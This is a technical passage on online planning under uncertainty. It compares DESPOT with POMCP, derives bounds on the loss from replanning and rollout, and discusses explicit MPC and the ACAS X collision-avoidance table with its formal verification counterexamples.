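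DESPOT scored higher than POMCP on every problem in the table, but the POMCP scores come from the rerun mentioned in the previous section and are lower than the published ones. Compared with POMCP's published scores, DESPOT is only slightly ahead on RockSample(7, 8), where POMCP scored 20.71, but still clearly ahead on RockSample(15, 15), with 18.64 against 15.32.

The two planners also used different default policies on most problems. In RockSample, DESPOT's default was weaker because it always moved east, while POMCP's went from rock to rock and sampled the promising ones. Both used the same default in PocMan. In Laser Tag, DESPOT's default used the robot's most likely position, but POMCP's could not because it had to depend only on the history.

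That difference explains only part of the Laser Tag result. A robot that always moves north scored −19.80, about the same as POMCP. With that policy as its default, DESPOT still scored between −15.80 and −10.35, depending on the upper bound.

A better default policy did not always give DESPOT a better result. In Laser Tag, a default policy that treats the most likely state as certain scored −9.97 on its own, and DESPOT improved it only to −9.83. DESPOT achieved its best score, −8.45, with a default policy that scored only −19.77 on its own.

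The size penalty made a large difference in PocMan, where DESPOT scored 269.64 without it, below POMCP. In RockSample, DESPOT did best in preliminary runs with no penalty. This fits the overfitting explanation, because RockSample has only three possible observations, so each group keeps plenty of scenarios.

### A golf cart among pedestrians

In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) ran DESPOT on a self-driving golf cart. The hidden part of the state was each pedestrian's intention, which was either to stand still or to go to a place such as a shop entrance or a bus stop. The model treated the positions of people and the vehicle as known because their measurement errors were small.

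The cart could not infer a pedestrian's goal from a single sensor reading, so it updated a probability for each goal as the pedestrian moved. If the chance that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement is 51%, a planner that acts on the most likely goal makes the cart accelerate to pass. The cart may then be going too fast to stop if the pedestrian steps into the road. DESPOT takes both possibilities into account when it picks a speed.

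Two planners controlled the vehicle. One searched for a path and set the steering angle about twice a second. The other, DESPOT, controlled only the speed along that path, choosing whether to accelerate, hold the speed or slow down. It ran three times a second, looked up to 90 steps ahead and considered the six nearest pedestrians. Even with positions rounded to half a metre, there were about 10³¹ possible observations.

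The model assumed that pedestrians never change their goals. To allow for those who did, the belief update kept the probability of every goal above zero. In one test on a busy campus plaza, a pedestrian stopped to make a phone call. "Standing still" became the most likely goal, but the cart kept slowing down until it was more certain, then drove past. Replanning corrected the outdated belief, though no search using this model could have anticipated the change. In another test, the cart drove through a crowd of almost 30 people.

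The cart had a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and braked automatically if anyone came within half a metre. These limits were separate from DESPOT's choice of speed.

Bai and colleagues could not recreate the same crowd for a fair comparison, so they measured performance in simulation, using recorded pedestrian movements. They ran more than 10,000 trials comparing DESPOT with its default policy, a simple controller that sets the speed according to the distance to the nearest person.

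| Measure | DESPOT | Default policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, as a fraction | 0.0043 | 0.0192 |
| Average time to destination | 38.57 s | 48.43 s |
| Total change in speed | 6.31 | 7.85 |

A near miss meant coming within half a metre of someone at more than 1 metre per second. Everything else was identical, so the differences in the table show what search added to the default policy. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the default policy is a weak baseline, and the recorded pedestrians did not react to the cart. The results therefore do not show how DESPOT compares with a stronger planner, or how people would respond to a cart using it.

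### Successors

Dividing the work between a path planner and a speed planner made the search manageable, but it also meant the search could not consider steering around someone. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, tested the effect of that restriction with the 2013 version of DESPOT. Their simulated robot had to catch up with a moving person among as many as 200 others. It drew 50 scenarios per search and replanned every half-second. In sparse crowds, planning only the speed worked about as well as planning speed and steering together. In the densest crowds, planning only the speed lowered the rate of safe interceptions by 31 percentage points and increased the time the robot needed by 44%. Restricting DESPOT to the path planner's route can therefore hurt performance more than the deeper search helps it.

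Other work has made the search faster. In *HyP-DESPOT*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2018) searched many paths through the tree in parallel on CPUs and ran the simulations at its leaves on GPUs. They report that this was up to several hundred times as fast as the original DESPOT in simulated robot tasks. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) presents VOPP, a GPU planner that uses a different method from DESPOT. On a RockSample-like problem with two rovers and 625 joint actions, VOPP clearly outperformed both HyP-DESPOT and POMCP at every time limit from 0.01 to 1 second per step.

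With continuous sensor readings, DESPOT's scenarios separate almost at once, so researchers often use POMCPOW and PFT-DPW instead. *VOiLA* (2026) describes these planners' approach as *progressive widening*, which adds observation branches gradually as the number of simulations grows. DESPOT is still a standard baseline. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) tests a new offline method against DESPOT, POMCPOW and the newer planner AdaOPS, with three seconds per step for each. *CAR-DESPOT* (2023) adds causal reasoning to DESPOT for robots in environments with hidden common causes.

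*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses DESPOT to help produce a written policy. A learning program queries DESPOT for the action it would choose after particular sequences of observations and builds a policy from the results. Because each search draws new scenarios, repeating a query could return a different action. The program therefore stores the first result and reuses it, which also saves computation.

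## How close replanning comes to the best complete plan

The case for replanning in place of a complete contingent plan rests on four premises:

- The agent needs an answer only for the contingencies that actually occur.
- It can find its next action without settling all the later ones.
- The actions chosen by separate searches add up to good behaviour.
- There is time to search before every action.

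If all four hold, replanning performs nearly as well as the best complete plan, without anyone having to write that plan down. In practice, each holds only under certain conditions, and researchers have proved bounds on the agent's loss when some of those conditions fail.

### Contingencies that never occur

During execution, the first premise is plainly true, since each run follows a single path through the tree.

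However, contingencies that never occur still affect the search. In the Tiger problem with waiting, the search has to determine what to do after every combination of growls to establish that listening is worth its penalty, although the agent will hear only one of those combinations.

The premise also depends on an acceptable action still being available when the contingency arises. Recursive feasibility ensures this for a model predictive controller, but a climber who has already fallen from the roof has no good action left to choose.

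### How much a limited search can lose

A planner that looks D steps ahead replaces everything beyond that point with estimated leaf values. Ross and colleagues note that if these estimates are wrong by at most e at any belief, and the search itself is exact, the value that the search assigns to the current belief is wrong by at most γ^D e. The bound shrinks with depth because each step up the tree multiplies it by the discount factor γ.

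The loss from acting on such values is larger. The search may underrate the best action by γ^D e and overrate another by the same amount, so its choice can be worse than the best one by up to 2γ^D e. The agent can make a mistake of this size at every step. Adding up the discounted losses gives

$$V^*(b) - V^{\pi}(b) \le \frac{2\gamma^D e}{1-\gamma}$$

where V* is the value of the best policy and V^π is the value of the planner's implicit policy. For D = 1, this is the bound of 2γe/(1 − γ) in *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025). The general form follows because a D-step search is a one-step search whose leaf values come from searching the remaining D − 1 steps, which has already reduced their error to γ^(D−1) e.

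With γ = 0.95 and e = 10, the limits are:

| Search depth D | Error in the value of the current belief | Loss from one decision | Total loss when replanning at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 12 | 239 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 31 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20 in total. A planner that knows nothing about the future can guess 10 at every leaf and never be wrong by more than 10. Its limits at depths 10 and 50 are uninformative because they exceed 20, the largest possible loss. The limit first drops below 20 at depth 59.

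The designer usually doesn't know e, because it depends on the optimal values. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that the loss from one-step search is at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between an upper and a lower bound on those values, or 21 times the gap for γ = 0.95. QMDP can supply the upper bound, and the value of any fixed policy can serve as the lower bound.

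### Why a short search often does better

These limits describe the worst case. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why planners with short horizons and rough leaf values often perform much better. One-step lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method on the equation that defines the optimal values. Newton's method solves equations by repeated linear approximation, and close to the solution each step roughly squares the error, so a small error in the leaf values leads to a much smaller loss in performance.

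The scalar system from the section on model predictive control shows the effect. Its state follows x_next = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² at each step, but here the state and the input have no limits. Without a discount, the general bound is infinite. The lowest possible total cost from x is about 4.24x².

| Leaf estimate | Horizon | First input | What the loop does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
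| 0 | 1 | 0 | The state doubles at every step | Infinite |
| 0 | 2 | −x | The state stays where it is | Infinite |
| 0 | 3 | −1.5x | The state halves at every step | 4.33x² |
| 5x² | 1 | −1.67x | The state falls to a third at every step | 4.25x² |

With a leaf estimate of 5x², which is 18% too high, a single step of lookahead is 0.3% worse than the optimum. With no leaf estimate, three steps come within about 2% of the optimum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the benefit of a deep search to two separate effects: the earlier levels of the search shrink the leaf error, and only the final choice of action is a Newton step.

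Bertsekas notes that with finitely many states and actions and discounted future rewards, a long enough lookahead is exactly optimal, however poor the leaf values are. Once the remaining error is smaller than the gap in value between the best action and the next best, it can no longer change the choice. This argument does not carry over directly to a POMDP, which has infinitely many beliefs, because the gap can be arbitrarily small near a belief where the best action changes from listening to opening a door.

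### Sparse sampling

An exact search to the depths in the first table is infeasible. The Tiger problem's full tree has about 8 × 10³⁸ branches at depth 50. Kearns and colleagues showed how sampling can remove one source of this growth, the number of states that may follow an action.

Their planner assumes the agent can see the state. For each action available in the current state, it draws C random next states from a simulator. It does the same from each of those, down to depth H, where it assigns a value of zero. Working back up, it averages the values of the C samples for each action and keeps the highest average at each state. The planner needs only the average value of the next states, which a small sample can estimate well even though it estimates the probability of each state poorly.

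With k actions, the running time is on the order of (kC)^H. Neither C nor H depends on the number of states, so planning takes as long with a thousand states as with infinitely many. The theorem guarantees that the resulting policy's value is within any chosen distance of the best possible value at every state.

The running time still grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, if there are two actions, γ = 0.95, rewards are at most 1, and the designer accepts a loss of 2 out of a possible 20, the theorem's formulas give H = 189 and a C of more than two trillion. The number of simulator calls then has about 2,400 digits. Sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces this number to its square root, which still has about 1,200 digits.

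Kearns and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid exponential growth if it has only a simulator. They hide a single reward at a random leaf of a binary tree. Nothing on the way down indicates where the reward is, so a planner has to try a large share of the leaves to find it. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that is 45 steps away is still worth about 0.1 now, and finding it takes on the order of 2⁴⁵ calls, or 35 trillion.

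McAllester and Singh adapted the method to POMDPs in 1999 by sampling observations. Ross and colleagues report that the theory requires too many samples for real-time use, yet planners using far fewer usually earn good rewards. Rewards in practical problems are rarely as hard to find as those in the binary tree, and a designer can add a leaf estimate or a default policy that guides the search towards them. DESPOT's guarantee depends on a similar condition, since it is strong only when a small policy tree performs well.

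### How separate decisions add up

Kearns and colleagues also prove a general bound on the loss from repeated choices. If the planner's action at every state is worse than the best one by at most β on average, counting all later consequences, then the planner's total loss is at most β/(1 − γ). The proof compares policies that follow the planner for some number of steps and then switch to optimal behaviour. Following the planner for one more step adds at most β to the loss, discounted by the delay, and these additions sum to at most β/(1 − γ).

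Each search therefore only has to choose well for the state it starts from, and the searches do not have to agree with each other. But this condition has to hold at every state the agent may reach, and even rare failures can add a lot to the total loss. Suppose that 99% of searches choose an action within 0.05 of the best, and the other 1% may choose any action. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, the limit on the total loss is 9 out of a possible 20, and the failed searches account for 8 of the 9.

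### When a broken plan is an improvement

Since the searches need not agree, a planner may intend one action for the next step and choose another when it gets there. This is often desirable. In *rollout*, the planner evaluates each available action by assuming that a fixed *base policy* will make every later decision. It takes the action with the best result and repeats the calculation at the next step, so the base policy never actually takes over.

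In the Tiger problem with γ = 0.95, a base policy that always listens has a value of −20. At each belief, the planner compares listening with opening a door, assuming it will only listen afterwards. This is the same choice it would face with one action left, so it opens a door only when it is more than 90% sure the tiger is behind the other one. It therefore listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, which is the optimal policy for the infinite-horizon problem and has a value of about 19.4 from the start.

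The first search predicts that the agent will listen forever and lose 20. If the agent followed that prediction as its plan, it would never open a door.

With exact values, rollout never does worse than its base policy. At each belief, taking the chosen action and then following the base policy is at least as good as following the base policy throughout, and the same holds at every later step. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for $n$-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) proves this by induction for programs that extend a sequence one item at a time. It also notes that a longer lookahead does not always improve rollout. According to Ross and colleagues, when the planner estimates the values by simulation, the guarantee holds only with high probability and enough samples.

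Rollout may also fail to improve on its base policy. In Bridge Crossing, with immediate rescue as the base policy, the agent calls for rescue at once, because doing better would require changing ten decisions together. Ross and colleagues describe a remedy called *parallel rollout*, which tries several base policies and performs at least as well as the best of them. Adding "keep walking forward" to the set would get the agent across.

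Bertsekas sees the same kind of improvement in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. Its trained neural network can pick a move instantly, but the program plays much better when it searches before each move.

### When replanning leads to dithering

The guarantee for rollout depends on leaf values that some policy could achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that lookahead from an arbitrary estimate has no such guarantee. The agent may then keep starting or postponing something because each search makes the same mistake about what lies just beyond its horizon.

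Suppose an agent can order a machine part for 5.9, and the part arrives ten steps later. The part is useless, so the best policy never orders one and has a value of 0. The planner looks ten steps ahead with γ = 0.95. Its leaf estimate wrongly assigns 10 to any state where a part has just arrived, and 0 to all others.

A part ordered now arrives exactly at the edge of the search, where it appears to be worth 0.95¹⁰ × 10, or about 6.0. This is slightly more than its price, so the planner returns the plan "order one part now, then nothing for nine steps". At the next step the horizon has moved, and the part already on its way will arrive too early to count, so the planner orders another. Although each plan contains only one order, the agent orders at every step, for a total discounted loss of 118.

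If the agent carried out each ten-step plan in full before searching again, it would order once every ten steps and lose only 14.7. The same difference appears in the general bounds. For an agent that follows each D-step contingent plan to the end, the limit on the loss is

$$\frac{2\gamma^D e}{1-\gamma^D}$$

With γ = 0.95 and e = 10, this is 29.8 at depth 10 and 1.7 at depth 50, compared with 239 and 31 for replanning at every step. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound with this denominator for a policy that does not replan after its initial actions. That bound doesn't extend to a planner that replans at every step, since the loss of 118 in the example is well above 29.8.

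The comparison shows that searching more often doesn't by itself strengthen the guarantee. But both bounds assume a correct model, so this isn't a reason for agents to generally follow their plans to the end. If the model is wrong or an unexpected disturbance occurs, the old plan may no longer fit the situation, and a new search can correct it.

### Paying for a search at every step

Offline planning does all its computing before the first decision, while online planning computes at every step. In Silver and Veness's tests, SARSOP's offline computation took about as long as 1,000 POMCP decisions. Over runs longer than that, offline planning needs less computing time in total, as long as the problem stays the same and is small enough to solve in advance.

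A planner can also reduce the work of replanning by making each search smaller or by skipping some searches. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) presents a method for each.

To shrink the search, the planner calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action. It gets the lower bound by ignoring some or all future observations, as open-loop planning does, and the upper bound by assuming that the hidden state will become visible, as QMDP does. If one action's lower bound is at least as high as every other action's upper bound, that action is optimal, and the planner can stop without building the full tree. Otherwise, it restores some of the missing observation branches and tries again.

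In the three-step Tiger problem with waiting, the two calculations put the value of opening a door between −45 and −25, listening between −1 and 19, and waiting between 0 and 20. The planner can rule out opening a door as its first action. To choose between listening and waiting, it has to branch on both growls, which here means building the full tree. The method saves time when most observations would not change the decision.

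In simulated tests, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, using noisy position signals from beacons. One version of the method cut the time for a ten-step run from 345.9 seconds to 20.7, a speed-up of 16.7 times, while the average return fell from 12.64 to 12.50. A version based on POMCP earned a slightly higher return in 0.05 seconds than POMCP did in 2.5, which Kong and Indelman count as a speed-up of about 50 times. That comparison used 20 runs, and the difference in returns was well within their spread.

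To skip a search, the planner calculates bounds on the value of each possible next action while the agent is still carrying out its current one. These bounds hold for every observation in a chosen set, such as the four most likely ones. If one action is best throughout the set, the agent has a small written plan to take that action immediately when the actual observation belongs to the set. Otherwise, it replans. When the bounds are exact, the planned action is the one that optimal replanning would have chosen.

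These bounds widen quickly when observations are informative. The formula multiplies the lower bound by the smallest probability of an observation divided by the largest, and divides the upper bound by the same factor. For the growls in the Tiger problem, the factor is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, for one skipped search and 0.03 for two. A sensor that reveals little has a factor near 1, so skipping a search barely widens the bounds.

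In a test of a robot moving through a tunnel, the planner skipped 24% of its searches. Its average return was 231.3, compared with 235.7 without skipping. Kong and Indelman attribute the difference to randomness in the simulations. The speed-ups of 16.7 and 50 times come from shrinking the search, not from skipping searches.

### Certain bounds for an unfinished search

When time runs out, a planner has to act on whatever part of the tree it has explored. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* shows how to calculate what the missing part could be worth. In the simpler version, the planner tracks the full belief but follows only some of the observations. If P_t is the probability that the first t observations all lie on branches it kept, then the calculated value of a policy over T steps is wrong by at most

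$$R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-P_t)$$

where R_max is the largest size of a single reward. The bound holds with certainty, however the planner chose the branches. By taking the highest upper bound at each decision, the planner also gets a limit on the value of the best policy, which it can use to discard actions and to decide where to search next. The paper builds these bounds into variants of POMCP and DESPOT.

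The uncertainty grows with depth. If the branches kept at each step cover 90% of the probability, together they cover only 35% after ten steps, and the value may be wrong by up to 4.1 times the largest reward. The method also needs the probabilities of states and observations, so a simulator that only returns samples is not enough.

Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, try to make planning less sensitive to sampling errors. Their planner, PORPP, improves its policy through many small updates and penalises each new policy for moving far from the previous one. After k updates, the loss is at most

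$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)(k+1)}\left[\frac{\gamma\left(4Q_{\max}+\frac{\ln|A|}{\eta}\right)}{1-\gamma}+\sum_{j=0}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\,\|E_j\|\right]$$

Here Q_max is the largest possible total reward, |A| is the number of actions, and a larger η allows bigger changes between policies. E_j is the running sum of the sampling errors up to update j, and ‖E_j‖ is its size at the worst belief and action. Only errors in opposite directions cancel in this sum. Because they cancel and the formula divides by k + 1, the loss depends on the average error across updates rather than the largest one.

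The formula gives a loose bound in practice. With γ = 0.99, as in the paper's tests, the first term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until about 40,000 updates have been made, even without sampling errors. Each of these updates would have to cover every reachable belief, whereas PORPP updates only the beliefs its search visits.

The two tests give more direct evidence. In one, a drone had to cross a maze without knowing which of two places it had started from, and could find its position only by touching a landmark. In the other, a rescue helicopter had to reach two victims in Corsica while no-fly zones changed at times it could not predict. The table shows success rates over 100 runs with 10 seconds of planning.

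| Planner | Maze | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| PORPP | 88% | 90% |
| Earlier planner that stays close to a fixed policy | 30% | 22% |
| POMCP | 13% | 0% |
| Suggested routes without planning | 29% | 0% |

With 15 seconds, PORPP's success rate in the maze rose to 94%. The comparison with POMCP partly reflects the designers' knowledge, because PORPP received suggested routes from a precomputed map, while POMCP chose among 16 evenly spaced directions. The earlier planner used the same suggested routes, so its much lower scores are better evidence for PORPP. Each PORPP search chose a fixed sequence of up to 10 moves in the maze, or up to 15 for the helicopter, so it did not replan at every step.

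The helicopter had no model of when the zones would change. It planned again with the new map, so it could react to a change but not prepare for one.

### A correct model and a correct belief

Almost all of these guarantees compare the planner with the best policy for its own model. They assume that the model's probabilities are right and that the search starts from the correct state or belief. Each also has conditions of its own:

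| Guarantee | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Limit on the loss from D-step lookahead | An exact search and a known limit on leaf errors |
| Sparse sampling | Visible states and enough samples |
| Rollout is no worse than its base policy | Exact values for the base policy, or enough simulations |
| Certain bounds for an unfinished search | Separate, countable states and observations with known probabilities |
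| Safe skipping of a search | Positive values and known observation probabilities |
| PORPP's average-error bound | Repeated updates of every reachable belief |

Even a perfect search can do harm if the model is wrong. Suppose the growl in the Tiger problem comes from the correct side only 70% of the time, but the agent's model still uses 85%. When one side leads by two growls, the agent calculates a 97% chance that the tiger is there and expects to earn 6.7 by opening the other door. The correct probability is 84%, and opening that door loses 7.1 on average. If the agent follows the best policy under its model, it loses about 2.4 per step, more than if it never opened a door.

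The theorem in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* is an exception, because it allows for errors in the model. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* gives the full formula, which applies to visible states. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world assign to any outcome of an action. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and leaf values between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), the part of the bound that comes from the model simplifies to

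$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This part of the bound does not depend on the search depth. With γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and probabilities wrong by one percentage point, it is 7.6 out of a possible 20, whether the planner looks 10 steps ahead or 90.

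## Writing the policy out in advance after all

Some control problems are small enough for engineers to compute the whole implicit policy before the system runs, which gives reviewers a written rule to examine. Engineers have done this for small model predictive controllers, where it is called *explicit MPC*, and for most of the logic of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

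### A controller on three lines

The one-step scalar controller from the section on model predictive control, with its terminal condition, is simple enough to write out by hand. At each state x it solves the following problem, in which 2x + u is the next state:

$$
\min_u\ u^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad -1 \le 2x+u \le 1,\quad -1\le u\le 1
$$

To solve this for every state at once, an engineer can guess which limits the best input will reach, solve the problem under that guess, and work out for which states the guess is right:

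- If the best input reaches no limit, it is simply the cheapest one, u = 0. The next state is then 2x, which is allowed if x lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
- If the next state reaches its upper limit, then 2x + u = 1, so u = 1 − 2x. This is the cheapest allowed input for x above 0.5, and it stays within the input limits up to x = 1.
- By symmetry, u = −1 − 2x for x between −1 and −0.5.

The complete policy is therefore

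$$
u(x)=\begin{cases}-1-2x & \text{if } -1\le x<-0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } -0.5\le x\le 0.5\\ 1-2x & \text{if } 0.5<x\le 1\end{cases}
$$

Substituting these inputs into the model gives a next state of −1, 2x or 1. All three lie between −1 and 1, which confirms recursive feasibility. The controller never converges because its input does not bring the state closer to zero in any region.

*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad and colleagues, 2002) presents an algorithm that derives such laws for any linear model with a quadratic cost and linear limits. The algorithm divides the state space into flat-sided *critical regions*. In region i, the input is K_i x + h_i, where K_i and h_i are fixed numbers or matrices. *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations* (Bemporad, 2015) notes that this lookup table gives exactly the same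 input as solving the optimisation problem online. Engineers typically tune an ordinary MPC controller in simulation, then generate the explicit version for the equipment.

The explicit version needs only simple arithmetic, and engineers can calculate its longest possible running time beforehand. Reviewers no longer have to consider what happens if the solver stops early. The law is also continuous, unlike that of the nonlinear controller described earlier, which had jumps. Within a region, both the input and the predicted next state are linear in x, so engineers can verify that they respect a linear limit throughout a bounded region by checking only its corners.

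### How the number of regions grows

Each region corresponds to one combination of limits that the best plan reaches. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) explains that every combination may need its own feedback law, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem or the horizon. The scalar example stays far below that limit:

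| Horizon | Limits on the inputs and the last state | Possible combinations | Regions that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 7 |
| 10 | 22 | About 4.2 million | 21 |

Most combinations never occur here, because the state is one-dimensional and the inputs reach their limits in a fixed order as x approaches 1. The controller applies only the first input. That input needs just five pieces at any horizon of two or more steps, because an engineer can merge neighbouring regions that share the same law.

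The growth is much faster with more state variables. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) tests a system of vehicles linked by springs and dampers. With the standard method, the number of regions explodes once the horizon reaches 10 steps or the system has more than three vehicles. The paper's alternative splits the problem into small parts with 432 regions in total, which take up 287 kB whatever the horizon or the number of vehicles. But the controller must then coordinate the parts through repeated calculations as it runs, so some of the optimisation moves back online.

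Jost and Mönnigmann also combine the two approaches, computing some of the law's structure in advance to speed up an online solver. They consider full explicit MPC useful only for small systems, and *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) likewise restricts it to problems with few decision variables and short horizons. Algorithms have improved, but *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025) still names exponential growth with the horizon as the main challenge.

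### A table for avoiding collisions

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses many hand-written rules to choose its advice. These rules assume that pilots respond in a fixed way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of TCAS, and the rules did not allow the system to reverse its advice to the other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration commissioned a successor, ACAS X, which replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers.

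Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* how they computed the table. They modelled an encounter as a decision process with visible states, which include the relative altitude and the vertical speeds of the two aircraft. They assigned a very large penalty to a near midair collision and a small one to an advisory to the pilot, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

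The computation uses dynamic programming, starting at the moment of possible collision and working backwards. For each state and each advisory, the program averages the costs of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the advisory. It takes the lowest total for any advisory as the cost of that state, then moves back another step.

The computation took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB, even though the model has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe. Unlike a contingent plan, the table needs only one set of costs for each state, regardless of how the aircraft reached it.

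In flight, ACAS X updates its belief about both aircraft every second. It looks up each action's costs in the states that the belief covers, weights them by the states' probabilities, and chooses the action with the lowest total. This is the QMDP method, so the costs in the table don't reflect whether an advisory would help the sensors. This matters little here because the sensors take new measurements every second whatever the advisory.

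The table therefore lists costs for states, while the choice for each belief still has to be calculated at run time. Suppose the belief is 70% that the aircraft are in state A and 30% that they are in state B, with these costs:

| Action | Cost in state A | Cost in state B | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 2 | 50 | 16.4 |
| Descend | 30 | 3 | 21.9 |
| No alert | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |

The system issues no alert, although that is not the best action in either state. A reviewer who read only the best action in each cell would not expect this choice.

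### Reading the table

Kochenderfer and colleagues plot the best action for slices of a simplified version of the table. When both aircraft are flying level and a collision is less than 5 seconds away, the best action is no alert. In the simplified model, pilots take exactly 5 seconds to respond, so an alert would come too late to help. If the model allows immediate responses, the alerting region extends closer to the moment of collision. The table for the real system assumes a wide range of response times.

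Another feature surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it can be best to delay an alert until it becomes clearer which one will end up higher. An early alert might be unnecessary or send the pilot in the wrong direction. The plots showed this behaviour, but explaining it required the model and the costs.

The designers improved the system mostly by studying how it performed. They tested each version on more than 100,000 encounters recorded by radar, on simulated encounters and in stress tests, and experts examined individual cases. The team then specified changes to the logic and repeated the tests. After six rounds, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS in simulation and issued 40% fewer alerts.

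It did worse on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The designers had not modelled these approaches explicitly. Pilots can also behave differently from the model. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that when a table assumes a fixed response to every alert, pilots who respond differently can make the system less safe.

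Writing the policy out as a table made it easier to standardise. Regulators can certify one table and give it to every manufacturer, and an update can replace the table without changing the code. The designers briefed RTCA, the US advisory committee on aviation standards, during development. In September 2018, RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard to replace TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

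### Proving where an advisory is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked a development version of the table against an independent model of flight. They define a near midair collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The table divides its state space into more than 29 million regions, too many for direct proof, so they split the work into two parts.

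First, they worked out for each advisory where the other aircraft can be without any risk of a near midair collision, provided that the pilot complies. Take an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. After t seconds, an aircraft that starts in level flight and does the minimum has climbed

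$$25t - \frac{25^2}{2\times 8.04} \approx 25t - 39 \text{ feet}$$

once it has reached the required rate, after about 3 seconds. It needs about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet. If the other aircraft approaches head-on at the same altitude and the distance closes at 800 feet per second, it must be at least 4,900 feet away when the pilot starts to respond. If the pilot first flies level for 5 seconds, the distance rises to 8,900 feet. A pilot who climbs faster than required only increases the separation, so the minimum climb settles the question for every way of complying.

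Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version of this argument with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion and discrete decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the work took hundreds of hours of human interaction and presents a way to automate part of it. The safe regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them for later versions.

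The second part was an exhaustive comparison over 648 billion combinations of sampled values for seven variables, such as relative altitude and closing speed. For each combination, a program looked up the advisory and tested whether the other aircraft was in the safe region. The whole comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. A planner that searched for one second at each state would need about 43 years on the same machines. A planner that used random sampling could also give a different answer on a second run.

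### The counterexamples

Jeannin and colleagues counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition while another available advisory met it. Their first condition required the advisory to be safe even if the system never changed it. They applied this test to about 196 billion states in which no advisory was yet in force and found around 15 billion counterexamples, or almost 8%.

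Most of these were not dangerous in themselves. ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice, or none, and strengthens it later if necessary. The researchers therefore defined a weaker condition, *safeable*, which an advisory meets if a later one can still correct it. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, the advisory failed this condition in between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion states, although a safeable alternative existed. In at least 11 billion more states, no advisory was safeable.

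In one counterexample to the stricter condition, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. The table advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once and no further advice follows, the aircraft is only about 30 feet below the other one when they meet 20 seconds later. If it had kept climbing, it would have been 560 feet above. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it.

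In one counterexample to the weaker condition, the other aircraft starts 300 feet above the pilot's and 1,500 feet away. It is descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft is descending at 2,000. The table's advice is to maintain the descent, but even the strongest later advisory is for only 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to stay clear. With the delays assumed in this case, it is also too late to reverse the advice. An initial instruction not to descend would have left a safe way out. The researchers turned such cases into test encounters for the designers.

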